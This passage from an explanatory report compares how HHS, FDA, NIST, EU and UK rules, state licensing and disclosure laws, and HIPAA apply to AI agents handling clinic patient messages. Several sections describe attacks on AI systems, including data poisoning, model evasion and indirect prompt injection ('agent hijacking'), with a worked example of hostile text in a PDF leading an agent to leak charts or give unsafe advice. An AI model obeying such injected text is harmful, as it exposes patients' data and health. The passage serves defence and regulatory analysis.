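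Lawyers tracking the rule expect a compromise. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, suspects that HHS will keep only the less controversial proposals that reduce risk the most. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks HHS is most likely to adopt a substantially revised rule and least likely to adopt the original text. HHS discusses AI in its commentary, not in the text of the proposed rule, so it could clarify its expectations about agents in guidance without waiting for a final rule.

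### What FDA asks of device makers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates an agent only if it counts as a medical device. If it does, the duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, not the clinic. The next section discusses which agents count as medical devices.

FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), is mostly advice, and FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. Two sets of rules behind the guidance are binding. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which are roughly devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must have plans for dealing with vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of software components. FDA's revised quality regulation, in effect since February 2, 2026, also requires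 risk management throughout a device's life.

FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers model likely threats, assess the third-party software they use and control what each user can do. FDA treats a delay in diagnosis or treatment as a possible harm from a cyberattack, so its approach is broader than HIPAA's, which focuses on data. Under this guidance, an attack that made a triage device underestimate emergencies would be a safety problem.

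FDA dealt with AI more specifically in a January 2025 draft on devices that use AI. The FDA draft lists seven risks that attackers could create or exploit:

- **Data poisoning:** someone puts false or altered data into the system, for example to distort diagnoses.
- **Model inversion or stealing:** someone works out private details from a model, or copies it.
- **Model evasion:** someone designs an input that makes the model classify a case wrongly.
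- **Data leakage:** someone gains access to sensitive data used to train or run the model.
- **Overfitting:** someone leaves the model too closely fitted to particular data, so that it copes badly with altered patient data.
- **Model bias:** someone introduces or worsens a bias, or exploits one that exists.
- **Performance drift:** someone gradually changes the data the model receives, and its accuracy falls.

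FDA's draft does not list prompt injection as a threat. The closest threat it lists is model evasion, but its description suits software that sorts scans or test results into categories better than an agent that converses and uses tools. The defence it suggests has the same limitation, because it includes strict checks that inputs match an expected pattern. Software can reject a potassium level of 400 as impossible, but a patient's message has no expected pattern. The draft also recommends penetration testing and tests with malformed input, which a manufacturer could choose to extend to hostile text.

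The draft is more useful on accidental drift, where accuracy changes without an attack because the patients, diseases or data have changed. FDA notes that people may be less likely to notice such a change when a process is highly automated and involves few humans. An agent that completes routine requests alone fits that description. FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor performance after release, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in 510(k) applications, which must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

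### NIST describes the problem best but cannot require anything

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency for technical standards. Its main catalogue of attacks on AI is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). They treat predictive and generative AI separately, and their list for generative AI includes both direct and indirect prompt injection. They explain that indirect injection can make a system unusable, or cause it to produce false output or leak private data, and that the person harmed is often its ordinary user. In a clinic, that would be the patient or the nurse.

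Like Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text. One option is to use several models with different permissions, much as Kearns did in the tests described earlier.

The catalogue covers attacks and deliberately leaves out inaccuracy and other faults that arise without an attacker. A clinic that used it as its only checklist would therefore miss an urgent care centre's honest mistake in a medication list.

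Vassilev and colleagues state that the document creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence, so a clinic cannot rely on it alone to show that it met its duties. HHS recommends another NIST publication, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, as a helpful resource for organisations that handle patient data.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on the same problem under the name "agent hijacking", NIST's other term for indirect prompt injection. NIST calls it a key area of focus, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that many AI agents were vulnerable. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how organisations secure their agents, and mentioned that some already use least privilege, which means giving software only the access its task requires (NIST, 2026). MeriTalk reported that CAISI warned hijacking and similar attacks could affect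 public safety if not addressed. The comment period lasted 60 days, and any resulting standards will be voluntary, according to CIO Dive.

### Europe and the UK

The EU AI Act covers threats specific to AI, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must take appropriate measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection, but this seems to fall under both the reference to deceptive inputs and a broader duty to resist outsiders who try to change a system's use or output.

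Article 15 would apply to only some clinic agents. The Act treats systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. An agent that only reschedules appointments would normally be in neither group. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, including emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

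In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has made the clearest statement about prompt injection. It advises limiting what an agent can do, but this advice is not binding. The centre's 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, issued with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others, also cover poisoned data, supply chains and monitoring a system's behaviour for changes.

Britain's health bodies impose broader duties. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates agents that count as medical devices, and their makers must manage risks and monitor the product after sale. NHS England's clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, apply to health software more widely. Both require a hazard log and a documented case that the product is safe enough to use. A practice deploying an intake agent would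 have to consider what happens if the agent leaves a symptom out of its summary, whether because of an attacker, a misleading document or the model itself. None of the American rules described above sets quite the same requirement for clinics.

### The lists compared

The table shows how each body's texts treat seven threats to a clinic's agent. "General duty" means a broad obligation would probably cover the threat without naming it. The table omits MHRA and NHS England because they rely on general duties for nearly every threat.

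| Threat | HHS, Security Rule | FDA, guidance and draft | NIST, attack catalogue | EU AI Act, Article 15 | UK National Cyber Security Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding now | Mostly advice | Advice | Binding from 2027 or 2028, high-risk systems only | Advice |
| Injected instructions | General duty | Nearest match is model evasion | Named | Nearest match is deceptive inputs | Named |
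| Data leakage | Named, as unauthorised disclosure | Named | Named | Named, as confidentiality attacks | Named |
| Poisoned training data | General duty | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Impersonated patients | Named, as identity checks | General advice on authentication | Absent | Absent | Absent from its AI guidance |
| Excess permissions | Named, as access control | General advice on authorisation | Advice on design | Absent | Named |
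| Vendor failure | Named, as duties of business associates | Advice on third-party software | Supply-chain attacks only | Tampered components only | Advice on supply chains |
| Performance drift | Absent | Named | Absent | General duty of consistent performance | Advice on monitoring |

None of the binding rules in the table that are now in force mentions prompt injection, poisoned training data or performance drift. When Article 15 takes effect, EU rules will mention poisoned training data but still not prompt injection.

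HIPAA has required identity checks for two decades, but newer lists of AI threats mostly leave out patient impersonation because they focus on attacks against the model. A caller who knows another patient's name and date of birth can impersonate that patient without attacking the model. Patients' own AI agents will make identity checks harder.

It is unclear whether regulators should name every threat. HHS defends the Security Rule's neutral wording because it can cover new technology without amendment, and a list written in 2013 would have left out language models. Naming a threat matters more for what organisations test than for what the rule covers. A vendor that has to document its defence against prompt injection will probably test it, while one that has to show "reasonable and appropriate" security may point to its encryption. If regulators issued guidance that named the threat and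 asked for test results on the exact model in use, the rule could stay flexible and clinics would know what to ask for.

### Where to report a failure

How an incident is reported depends on what went wrong. HIPAA's reporting channels cover health data and FDA's cover medical devices, and an unsafe answer from an agent may fall under neither. The table applies the US rules to four invented outcomes of the refill request described earlier.

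| What happened | Who must report | Who may report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the woman another patient's records | The vendor, if it discovers the error, must tell the clinic. The clinic must tell HHS, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. | Anyone may complain to HHS |
| The agent was a medical device, and its advice contributed to a serious injury | The manufacturer must tell FDA. A hospital must tell the manufacturer. | Clinicians and patients may tell FDA through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting system |
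| The agent was not a device, and its advice contributed to the same injury | Nobody, under HIPAA or FDA's device rules | The clinic may tell the vendor or a patient safety organisation |
| A nurse spotted hostile text in the PDF before the agent acted on it | Nobody outside the clinic. If the vendor noticed first, it would have to tell the clinic. | The clinic may tell the vendor |

A clinic must report a data breach that affects 500 or more people to HHS within 60 days of discovering it. For smaller breaches, the clinic has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year. A later section covers notice to patients.

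FDA requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Hospitals and some other facilities must report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer. Doctors' offices have no such duty. This leaves a gap, because a small practice may be the only organisation that knows both what the agent told the patient and what happened afterwards.

The third row is the most worrying. Under a 2005 federal law, patient safety organisations can collect confidential reports of almost any error, but clinics choose whether to send them. Some states require hospitals to report certain serious events, whatever the cause. Without either kind of report, an agent's dangerous advice might go unrecorded outside the clinic unless the patient complains or sues.

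The EU and Britain also split incident reporting across several systems. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days and within 10 if someone dies. Medical devices already have their own reporting system, so for them the Act adds only a duty to report violations of fundamental rights. In Britain, device makers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and patients and clinicians can report through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS staff can also record harm and near misses in the health service's national database of safety events, even if the software is not a medical device.

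Reports of near misses, such as the one in the fourth row, would help most with prompt injection. A clinic that finds hostile text in a PDF cannot tell whether it is a prank or part of a campaign, but a body that received the same report from 20 clinics could. The US has no compulsory channel for collecting these reports, which is one reason nobody has a good estimate of how often such attacks occur.

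## When is such an agent a medical device or an unlicensed practitioner, and must patients be told?

An agent's legal status in the US depends mainly on what its output is for and who receives it. Software that only books visits is not a medical device, and software that advises clinicians often isn't one either, but software that gives patients medical advice generally is. Separately, states decide who may practise medicine, and some require clinics to tell patients when AI has written to them or helped to treat them.

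### The two exclusions in US device law

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from that definition, and two of these exclusions matter most for clinic agents.

The first covers administrative support for a health care facility. The statute's examples include appointment schedules, billing and admissions.

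The second covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician make decisions about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints information about the patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
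- It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Advice to patients fails the third condition, and FDA states explicitly that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The exclusion is based on the assumption that a trained person will judge the advice before anyone acts on it, which a patient usually can't do.

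The fourth condition is hard for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm and what data it used. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know what data that model was trained on. One of FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but FDA still considers the tool a device, partly because clinicians cannot see which variables influenced a recommendation.

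FDA also doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it, and the guidance notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. But the legal test depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on how carefully clinicians read its output. A well-documented product could pass even if its users approved nearly everything, and earlier sections described how often reviewers miss errors.

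### What FDA changed in January 2026

The main change concerns software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that such software failed the third condition under the 2022 guidance because it did not offer a list of options. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This should help makers of reply-drafting tools, since a draft normally recommends one course of action.

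The new leniency does not extend to urgent decisions. It covers software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, but not software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington concluded in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that it was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

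None of the examples in the guidance is a conversational agent. FDA has discussed generative AI mainly through its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding. The committee's first meeting, in November 2024, covered how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its second, in November 2025, considered mental health products, starting with a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. Neither meeting produced rules for clinic agents.

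As of August 2026, FDA had not authorised any device built purely on generative AI, according to Chambers. The maker of a conversational triage agent would therefore struggle to find the comparable existing device that a 510(k) application requires. It would probably need FDA's de novo route, which is for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device.

### Where each kind of agent falls

FDA has not classified these agents one by one, so the table is an inference from the statute and the guidance.

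| Agent's task | Likely US status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a visit | Not a device | Using symptoms to decide how soon the visit should be |
| Taking a history and summarising it for a clinician | Probably not a device | Telling the patient what may be wrong |
| Drafting a reply for a clinician to review | Probably not a device, if the clinician can see the basis for any advice | Sending medical advice without review |
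| Ranking messages by urgency for a nurse | Device, if it looks for emergencies | Limiting it to problems that are not time-critical |
| Telling a patient how soon to seek care | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules | FDA withdrawing its leniency |
| Passing on a refill request, or checking it for drug interactions | Not a device | Deciding that the patient should get the drug |

A clinic can therefore change an agent's status by changing a setting. If a nurse reviews a draft about the woman's swollen ankles, the draft is advice to a professional, but if the clinic turns review off, the same text becomes advice to a patient. FDA judges intended use from the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A vendor's statement that its agent gives no clinical advice helps, but it would be less convincing if the vendor knew that the agent regularly gave such advice.

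FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for some patient triage software. Its older policy on mobile medical apps includes symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor, and questionnaires that recommend the right type of facility. The January guidance leaves this policy in place. FDA wrote the policy with fixed questionnaires in mind, so it's unclear whether it covers an agent that converses freely.

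If it does, an agent that tells a patient whether to go to the emergency department may face less scrutiny than software that alerts a nurse to the same emergency. FDA lists alerts about life-threatening conditions, such as stroke and sepsis, among the products it intends to focus on. This seems backwards, because only the nurse's software has a professional checking it.

Who receives the advice matters less under EU law. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which requires an outside assessment before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Triage software would normally need this assessment whether a nurse or a patient reads the result, and it would then also be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties described earlier.

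### Practising medicine without a licence

Device law regulates the agent as a product, but what the agent does can also fall under state licensing law. Every state restricts the practice of medicine to licence holders, and the definition usually includes diagnosing or treating a particular person. A leaflet saying that amlodipine can cause swelling is general information. Telling the woman in the example that amlodipine is causing her swelling, and that she can safely keep taking it, is individual medical advice. A nurse could give some of that advice within the limits of a nursing licence and the clinic's protocols, but a receptionist could not.

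Software cannot hold a licence, so clinics normally have a licensed person adopt the agent's output as their own, as when a doctor edits and sends a draft. If nobody reviews the advice, it is much less clear who is practising medicine. It could be the clinic that switched the agent on, the vendor that built it, or both.

The rule for prescribing is clearer. Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and states decide which professions qualify. An agent can prepare a renewal, but a licensed person has to authorise it. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. Chambers reported in August 2026 that the bill had not left committee. Utah has instead waived enforcement of its licensing rules for a pilot, which a later section covers.

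Some states have acted against software that implies it has a licence. California's AB 489 prohibits AI products from using terms, in advertising or conversation, that suggest a licensed person is providing the care. The state's licensing boards can enforce it against companies that develop or deploy the software. An agent that introduced itself as "Nurse Emma" would clearly risk violating the law. Chambers gives the effective date as January 1, 2026. *AI Governance in Health Care*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, gives January 2027, which appears to be a mistake because California enacted the law in October 2025 and its statutes normally take effect the following January.

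AB 489 regulates the impression an agent gives but not the quality of its advice, so an agent that clearly presents itself as software could give dangerous advice without breaking this law.

States can also use laws that predate AI, as Pennsylvania did when it sued Character.AI, which runs a consumer chatbot service, for the unauthorised practice of medicine. Baker Donelson describes this as the first such state action against the company. The state alleges that a chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. Clinics are unlikely to deploy a chatbot that does this.

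Illinois has gone further with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from delivering therapy independently. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and for supporting work such as notes, but they need the patient's written consent if the software records or transcribes a session. A therapy clinic in Chicago could therefore let an agent book appointments. But if a patient wrote in the booking chat that she felt hopeless, a comforting reply from the agent might count as therapeutic communication, so the clinic would need to send the message to a person.

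### What California, Texas and Utah require clinics to disclose

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is the disclosure law that fits patient messaging most closely. It applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health. The message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, on screen throughout a continuous chat, and at both the start and end of an audio message. Messages about scheduling, billing and other clerical matters are exempt.

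The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed. Most of the drafting tools described earlier rely on this kind of review, so patients in California may receive many AI-written messages without a label.

Texas has two rules on disclosing AI use to patients. According to Baker Donelson, one requires practitioners to disclose when they use AI for diagnosis and to review every record AI creates. The other, part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires providers to disclose AI use in diagnosis or treatment. In Utah, licensed professionals must prominently disclose when a patient is interacting with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, such as one that collects health information to give medical advice.

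| State | Main duty | Does a clinician's review remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Label AI-generated messages about a patient's health | Yes |
| Texas | Disclose AI use in diagnosis or treatment | No |
| Utah | Disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI | Not expressly, but a patient who receives a nurse's edited reply may not be dealing with AI |
| Arizona, from January 2027 | Obtain documented consent before providing services that involve AI | The rule concerns consent before the service, so later review would not replace it |

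Colorado's new AI law, which also takes effect in January 2027, will matter less to clinics. Baker Donelson reports that it replaces a much broader 2024 act and exempts organisations covered by HIPAA from most of its duties.

### The incentive in California's exemption

The argument for the exemption is that a doctor who has read and approved a message is responsible for it, much as if they had started from a template. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to keep a person involved, because doing so lets them avoid the label. In the survey described earlier, patients were slightly less satisfied when they knew that AI wrote a reply.

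The trouble is that AB 3030 does not define an adequate review, set a minimum time or require clinics to keep a record of it. GPT-4's drafts in the Boston simulation averaged 169 words. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, which is an assumption, one draft takes about 42 seconds:

1,000 × 42 seconds ≈ 11.7 hours

1,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

A clinic whose staff skimmed each draft for ten seconds would save almost nine hours per 1,000 messages. Skimming arguably does not count as having "read and reviewed" a message, but a patient or regulator would find it difficult to prove that staff had only skimmed. Patients whose reviewer barely looked at their message would therefore be among the least likely to learn that AI wrote it.

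AB 3030 does not require clinics to review the agent's messages. A clinic can fully automate them by adding the disclaimer and contact details, which cost almost nothing. Licensing law would then be the main restraint on what the agent may tell patients.

Clinics could improve the incentive by logging who reviewed each message and how long it was open, or by telling patients that software generated part of a message and a named person edited it, as UC San Diego did. Texas avoids the problem by requiring disclosure whether or not a person reviewed the message. But a general notice on a patient's first visit gives them little information about who wrote any particular message, and people may stop noticing labels that appear on everything.

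### Calls in an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A clinic therefore needs a patient's consent before its voice agent calls their mobile phone, except in an emergency.

The FCC treats patients who give a clinic their number as having consented to calls about their care, unless they have told the clinic otherwise. That consent would normally cover an appointment reminder but not a promotion for a cosmetic procedure, because advertising calls generally require written consent. Health care calls to home landlines that are covered by HIPAA have a separate exemption, limited to one call a day and three a week.

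These rules apply to calls the clinic makes, including when an agent calls a patient back, but not to calls from patients that the agent answers. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. An agent that made 2,000 calls without consent could cost a clinic $1 million.

The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the act. A court could therefore decide that AI voices are not "artificial", but the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely. The act requires the caller to identify the business responsible for the call, but it doesn't require the caller to disclose that the voice is AI. State laws such as AB 3030 may require that disclosure when the call concerns a patient's health.

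### The federal rule that removed AI labels

Clinics are about to lose a source of information about these tools. ONC, the federal health IT office also known as ASTP, certifies health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems that supply predictive tools have had to provide 31 facts about each tool, including who funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are.

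ONC's HTI-5 final rule of October 26, 2026, drops this requirement. It also ends the duty to manage the tools' risks, which included checking for declining performance, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Both changes take effect on December 28. ONC scaled back much of the rest of its plan. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

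ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules already deal with the safety of algorithms. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on the blog Nonalgorithmic, reports that most commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not clinicians. That seems a strong reply, because a description of training data is useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the tool, even if a nurse with 40 messages to answer has no use for it.

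ONC's point about FDA is only partly right. Under FDA guidance, software that advises clinicians should come with a plain description of its data and testing if it is to stay outside device regulation, so some of the same information may still be available. But the guidance is not binding, and it does not cover administrative agents.

The loss for patient messaging may be modest. The labels mainly covered predictive tools supplied by the record-system developer, and a tool that drafts friendly replies may not have counted as predictive. The national survey described earlier found that most hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot get it only from sources other than that developer, so many of those chatbots probably never had a label. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital system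 may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small practice probably does not.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

Federal attempts to override state AI laws had not removed any of these duties by August 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told agencies to develop standards that might override state rules, and attached conditions to some federal funding. Chambers notes that the order does not itself cancel any state law, so clinics have to comply while the legal challenges proceed.

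Disclosure laws look more vulnerable to challenge than licensing laws. The order specifically opposes state rules that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and a challenger could make that argument against AB 3030's disclaimer. States have regulated the medical profession for well over a century, and Baker Donelson notes that draft federal legislation might not affect their licensing and consumer protection laws. If so, a state could lose the power to make a clinic label its agent's messages but still prosecute the clinic for letting the agent practise medicine.

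## What does privacy law require when an agent reads a patient's words?

HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a US clinic pass a patient's message to an AI agent without asking her if the clinic uses the message for her care or to run its own services and has the required contract with its vendor. Most of the difficulty arises when a vendor wants to keep the message afterwards or train a model on it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, the rule covers how organisations use and disclose protected health information, patients' rights, and administrative duties such as staff training. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces it.

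### Permission to use the message

A clinic does not need a patient's written authorisation to use her information for treatment, payment or "health care operations", which include running and improving its own services. In the refill example, reading the woman's message, checking her chart and drafting a reply count as treatment. A manager's quality review of a sample of last week's replies counts as operations. But the clinic would need her written authorisation before it took a drug company's money to promote a rival blood-pressure tablet to her.

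One agent could do all of these jobs, so a clinic has to check each purpose separately rather than approving the software as a whole. Some records also have stricter rules. Federally assisted addiction treatment programmes generally need a patient's consent to share treatment records, and an agent that searches a whole chart may come across those records.

### The contracts behind the agent

The clinic must sign a business associate contract with the agent's vendor before any patient message reaches the agent, and the vendor must sign a similar contract with the model provider. The clinic may therefore not know whose model processed a patient's message unless it asks.

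Several of the contract's compulsory terms matter for agents:

- The vendor may use the information only for the purposes in the contract, which generally cannot go beyond what the clinic could do itself.
- It must report any unauthorised use to the clinic.
- It must help the clinic give patients copies of their records.
- When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the information if that is feasible.

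### How much of the chart the agent may read

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires clinics and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more information than a task needs. The standard has an exception for information that a clinic discloses to a health care provider for treatment, or that a provider requests for treatment. The exception does not cover use inside the clinic, where the clinic has to decide which roles need which information. It also doesn't clearly cover what a clinic sends to an AI vendor, because the vendor isn't treating anyone.

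For the refill, the agent needs the medication list, allergies, recent blood pressure readings and kidney test results, and probably the note from the last visit. It doesn't appear to need a counselling record from 2011. Where the standard applies, a clinic may not use or disclose an entire chart unless it can justify needing all of it.

Showing the agent too little of the record is also risky, because an old cardiology letter might explain the swelling. The agent could start with a few documents and request others one at a time, with ordinary software logging each request. This would also limit how much of the record an attacker could reach through an injected instruction.

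### Keeping the transcript

State laws, not HIPAA, set how long a clinic must keep medical records, and the periods vary. HIPAA's six-year retention rule applies to compliance documents, such as policies and risk assessments.

An agent's transcript may be part of the medical record even if nobody intended it to be. If staff use the transcript to make decisions about a patient, it belongs to what HIPAA calls the designated record set, and the patient has a right to a copy. A clinic that saved only the agent's summary would have to get the transcript from its vendor.

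Model providers often keep inputs for a few weeks to look for misuse, unless a business customer arranges otherwise. A clinic's deletion schedule therefore achieves little unless the contracts also bind the provider. But deleting everything immediately would destroy the evidence a clinic needs to investigate a prompt injection or a missed symptom. The best arrangement is probably for the clinic to keep transcripts on its own systems for a fixed period and for outside companies to keep nothing.

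### Training a model on patients' messages

If a clinic uses last year's messages to adjust its own agent so that the agent asks patients better questions, this probably counts as improving its services, which HIPAA allows. A project designed to produce general knowledge is research, which requires the patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or data from which the clinic has removed most identifiers.

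A vendor that wants to use identifiable messages to improve a product it sells to everyone is in a weaker position, because it may use them only as its contract allows, and the clinic can't grant a permission it doesn't have. HIPAA lets a contract permit a vendor to use the information for its own "management and administration", but applying that to product development seems hard to justify when the improvement benefits other customers. A discount in exchange for data is also risky, because HIPAA forbids the sale of protected health information without authorisation, and payment need not be in cash.

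Training is also hard to undo, because no developer can reliably remove one patient's message from a finished model, even if the vendor deletes the database that held it. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Clinics that object to training should say so in the contract before they send the vendor any messages.

### Why free text is hard to de-identify

Vendors can avoid these limits by de-identifying the messages, because HIPAA does not apply to properly de-identified data. They need the clinic's permission even for that step. HIPAA accepts two methods:

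- **Safe Harbor:** the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full dates and most geographic details smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.
- **Expert Determination:** a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the analysis.

Identifying details are harder to remove from a message than from a table because they can appear anywhere in the text. Suppose the woman had added that she could barely stand through Saturday's match, and that she is the only female rugby referee in her county. Software that looks for names, dates and phone numbers would miss that she is the only female referee. Safe Harbor also requires the removal of any other unique identifying characteristic, so someone would have to notice that detail for the message to meet the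 standard.

Even accurate software leaves a lot behind when the dataset is large. Suppose it removes 99% of identifiers from 100,000 messages that contain two each:

100,000 × 2 × 0.01 = 2,000 identifiers left

The vendor would not know which messages contained them.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a submission to HHS from a privacy group unrelated to the record-system vendor Epic, gives two examples of identifiers surviving de-identification, both involving Google. Chest X-rays still showed patients' jewellery, and hospital records from Chicago still had treatment dates and doctors' notes. EPIC describes both as exposing patients, which overstates what happened. According to the headline of the news article it cites, Google "almost" made the X-rays public, and the Chicago records went to Google under an agreement with the hospital. In 2023, a federal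 appeals court upheld the dismissal of a patient's lawsuit over those records because he had not shown that the sharing harmed him. The examples are good evidence that de-identification can leave identifiers in place, but only weak evidence that anyone has misused them.

EPIC also cites a 2019 paper by Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, who estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The risk should be much lower for data that meets Safe Harbor, because the standard removes some of the most revealing attributes, such as the full date of birth, but free text can reintroduce them.

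### What counts as a breach, and who must be told

Under HIPAA, a breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. HIPAA presumes that an unpermitted use or disclosure is a breach. A clinic can avoid sending notices only by showing a low probability that the information was compromised. It must consider at least:

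- how sensitive the information is, and how easily it identifies someone
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the clinic has reduced the risk, for example by obtaining a reliable promise of deletion

The notice rules exempt some honest mistakes inside an organisation, such as a nurse opening the wrong chart in good faith and not using or sharing the information in it. They also exempt properly encrypted data, but this rarely helps with an agent, which has to read the decrypted text.

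The clinic must write to each affected patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The letter must explain what happened, what kinds of information were involved, how patients can protect themselves and what the clinic is doing in response. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also tell prominent local media. It must notify HHS on the timetable given earlier.

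A vendor that discovers a breach has up to 60 days to tell the clinic, and the clinic's own 60 days can start when the vendor reports it. If the vendor discovers a leak on March 1 and reports it on April 30, the clinic's deadline may not arrive until June 29. The clinic gets less time if it controls the vendor's work closely enough to make the vendor its agent in the legal sense, because HIPAA then treats the clinic as having known since March 1. A contract can shorten the vendor's deadline to a few days. State law may also be stricter. California gives licensed clinics and hospitals 15 business days to tell both the patient and the state.

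### Does it matter that someone tricked the agent?

HIPAA's definition of a breach does not depend on fault. If hostile text in the PDF made the agent send the woman's chart to a stranger, the disclosure would be just as unauthorised as if an employee had sent it. HHS already treats phishing this way, although in phishing the attacker deceives a person. In 2023, Lafourche Medical Group, a Louisiana practice, paid $480,000 in HHS's first settlement over a phishing attack. HHS found that it had not done a risk analysis before the attack.

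The table applies the definition to five invented outcomes. The answers are inferences from the rule's wording.

| What the misled agent did | Reportable breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the woman's chart to an outside address | Almost certainly | A stranger received identifiable information |
| Put another patient's test results in its reply to her | Probably | She was not entitled to see them, though a promise to delete them lowers the risk |
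| Opened other patients' charts, but software blocked the outgoing message | Unclear | The access was unauthorised, but logs might show that no person saw anything |
| Added a false diagnosis to her chart | Probably not | Nobody obtained her information, though the vendor may have to report a security incident to the clinic |
| Told her that the swelling was harmless | No | The advice was dangerous, but it disclosed nothing |

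In the third case, good logs could save a clinic from sending thousands of notification letters, because without them the clinic would struggle to overcome the presumption that a breach occurred.

### The Johns Hopkins notice

Patient data can reach an AI company without any attack. Diaz (2026) reported in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* that Johns Hopkins notified the patients in October 2026 that a worker had uploaded patient data to an AI tool Hopkins had not approved. Hopkins investigated and offered credit monitoring.

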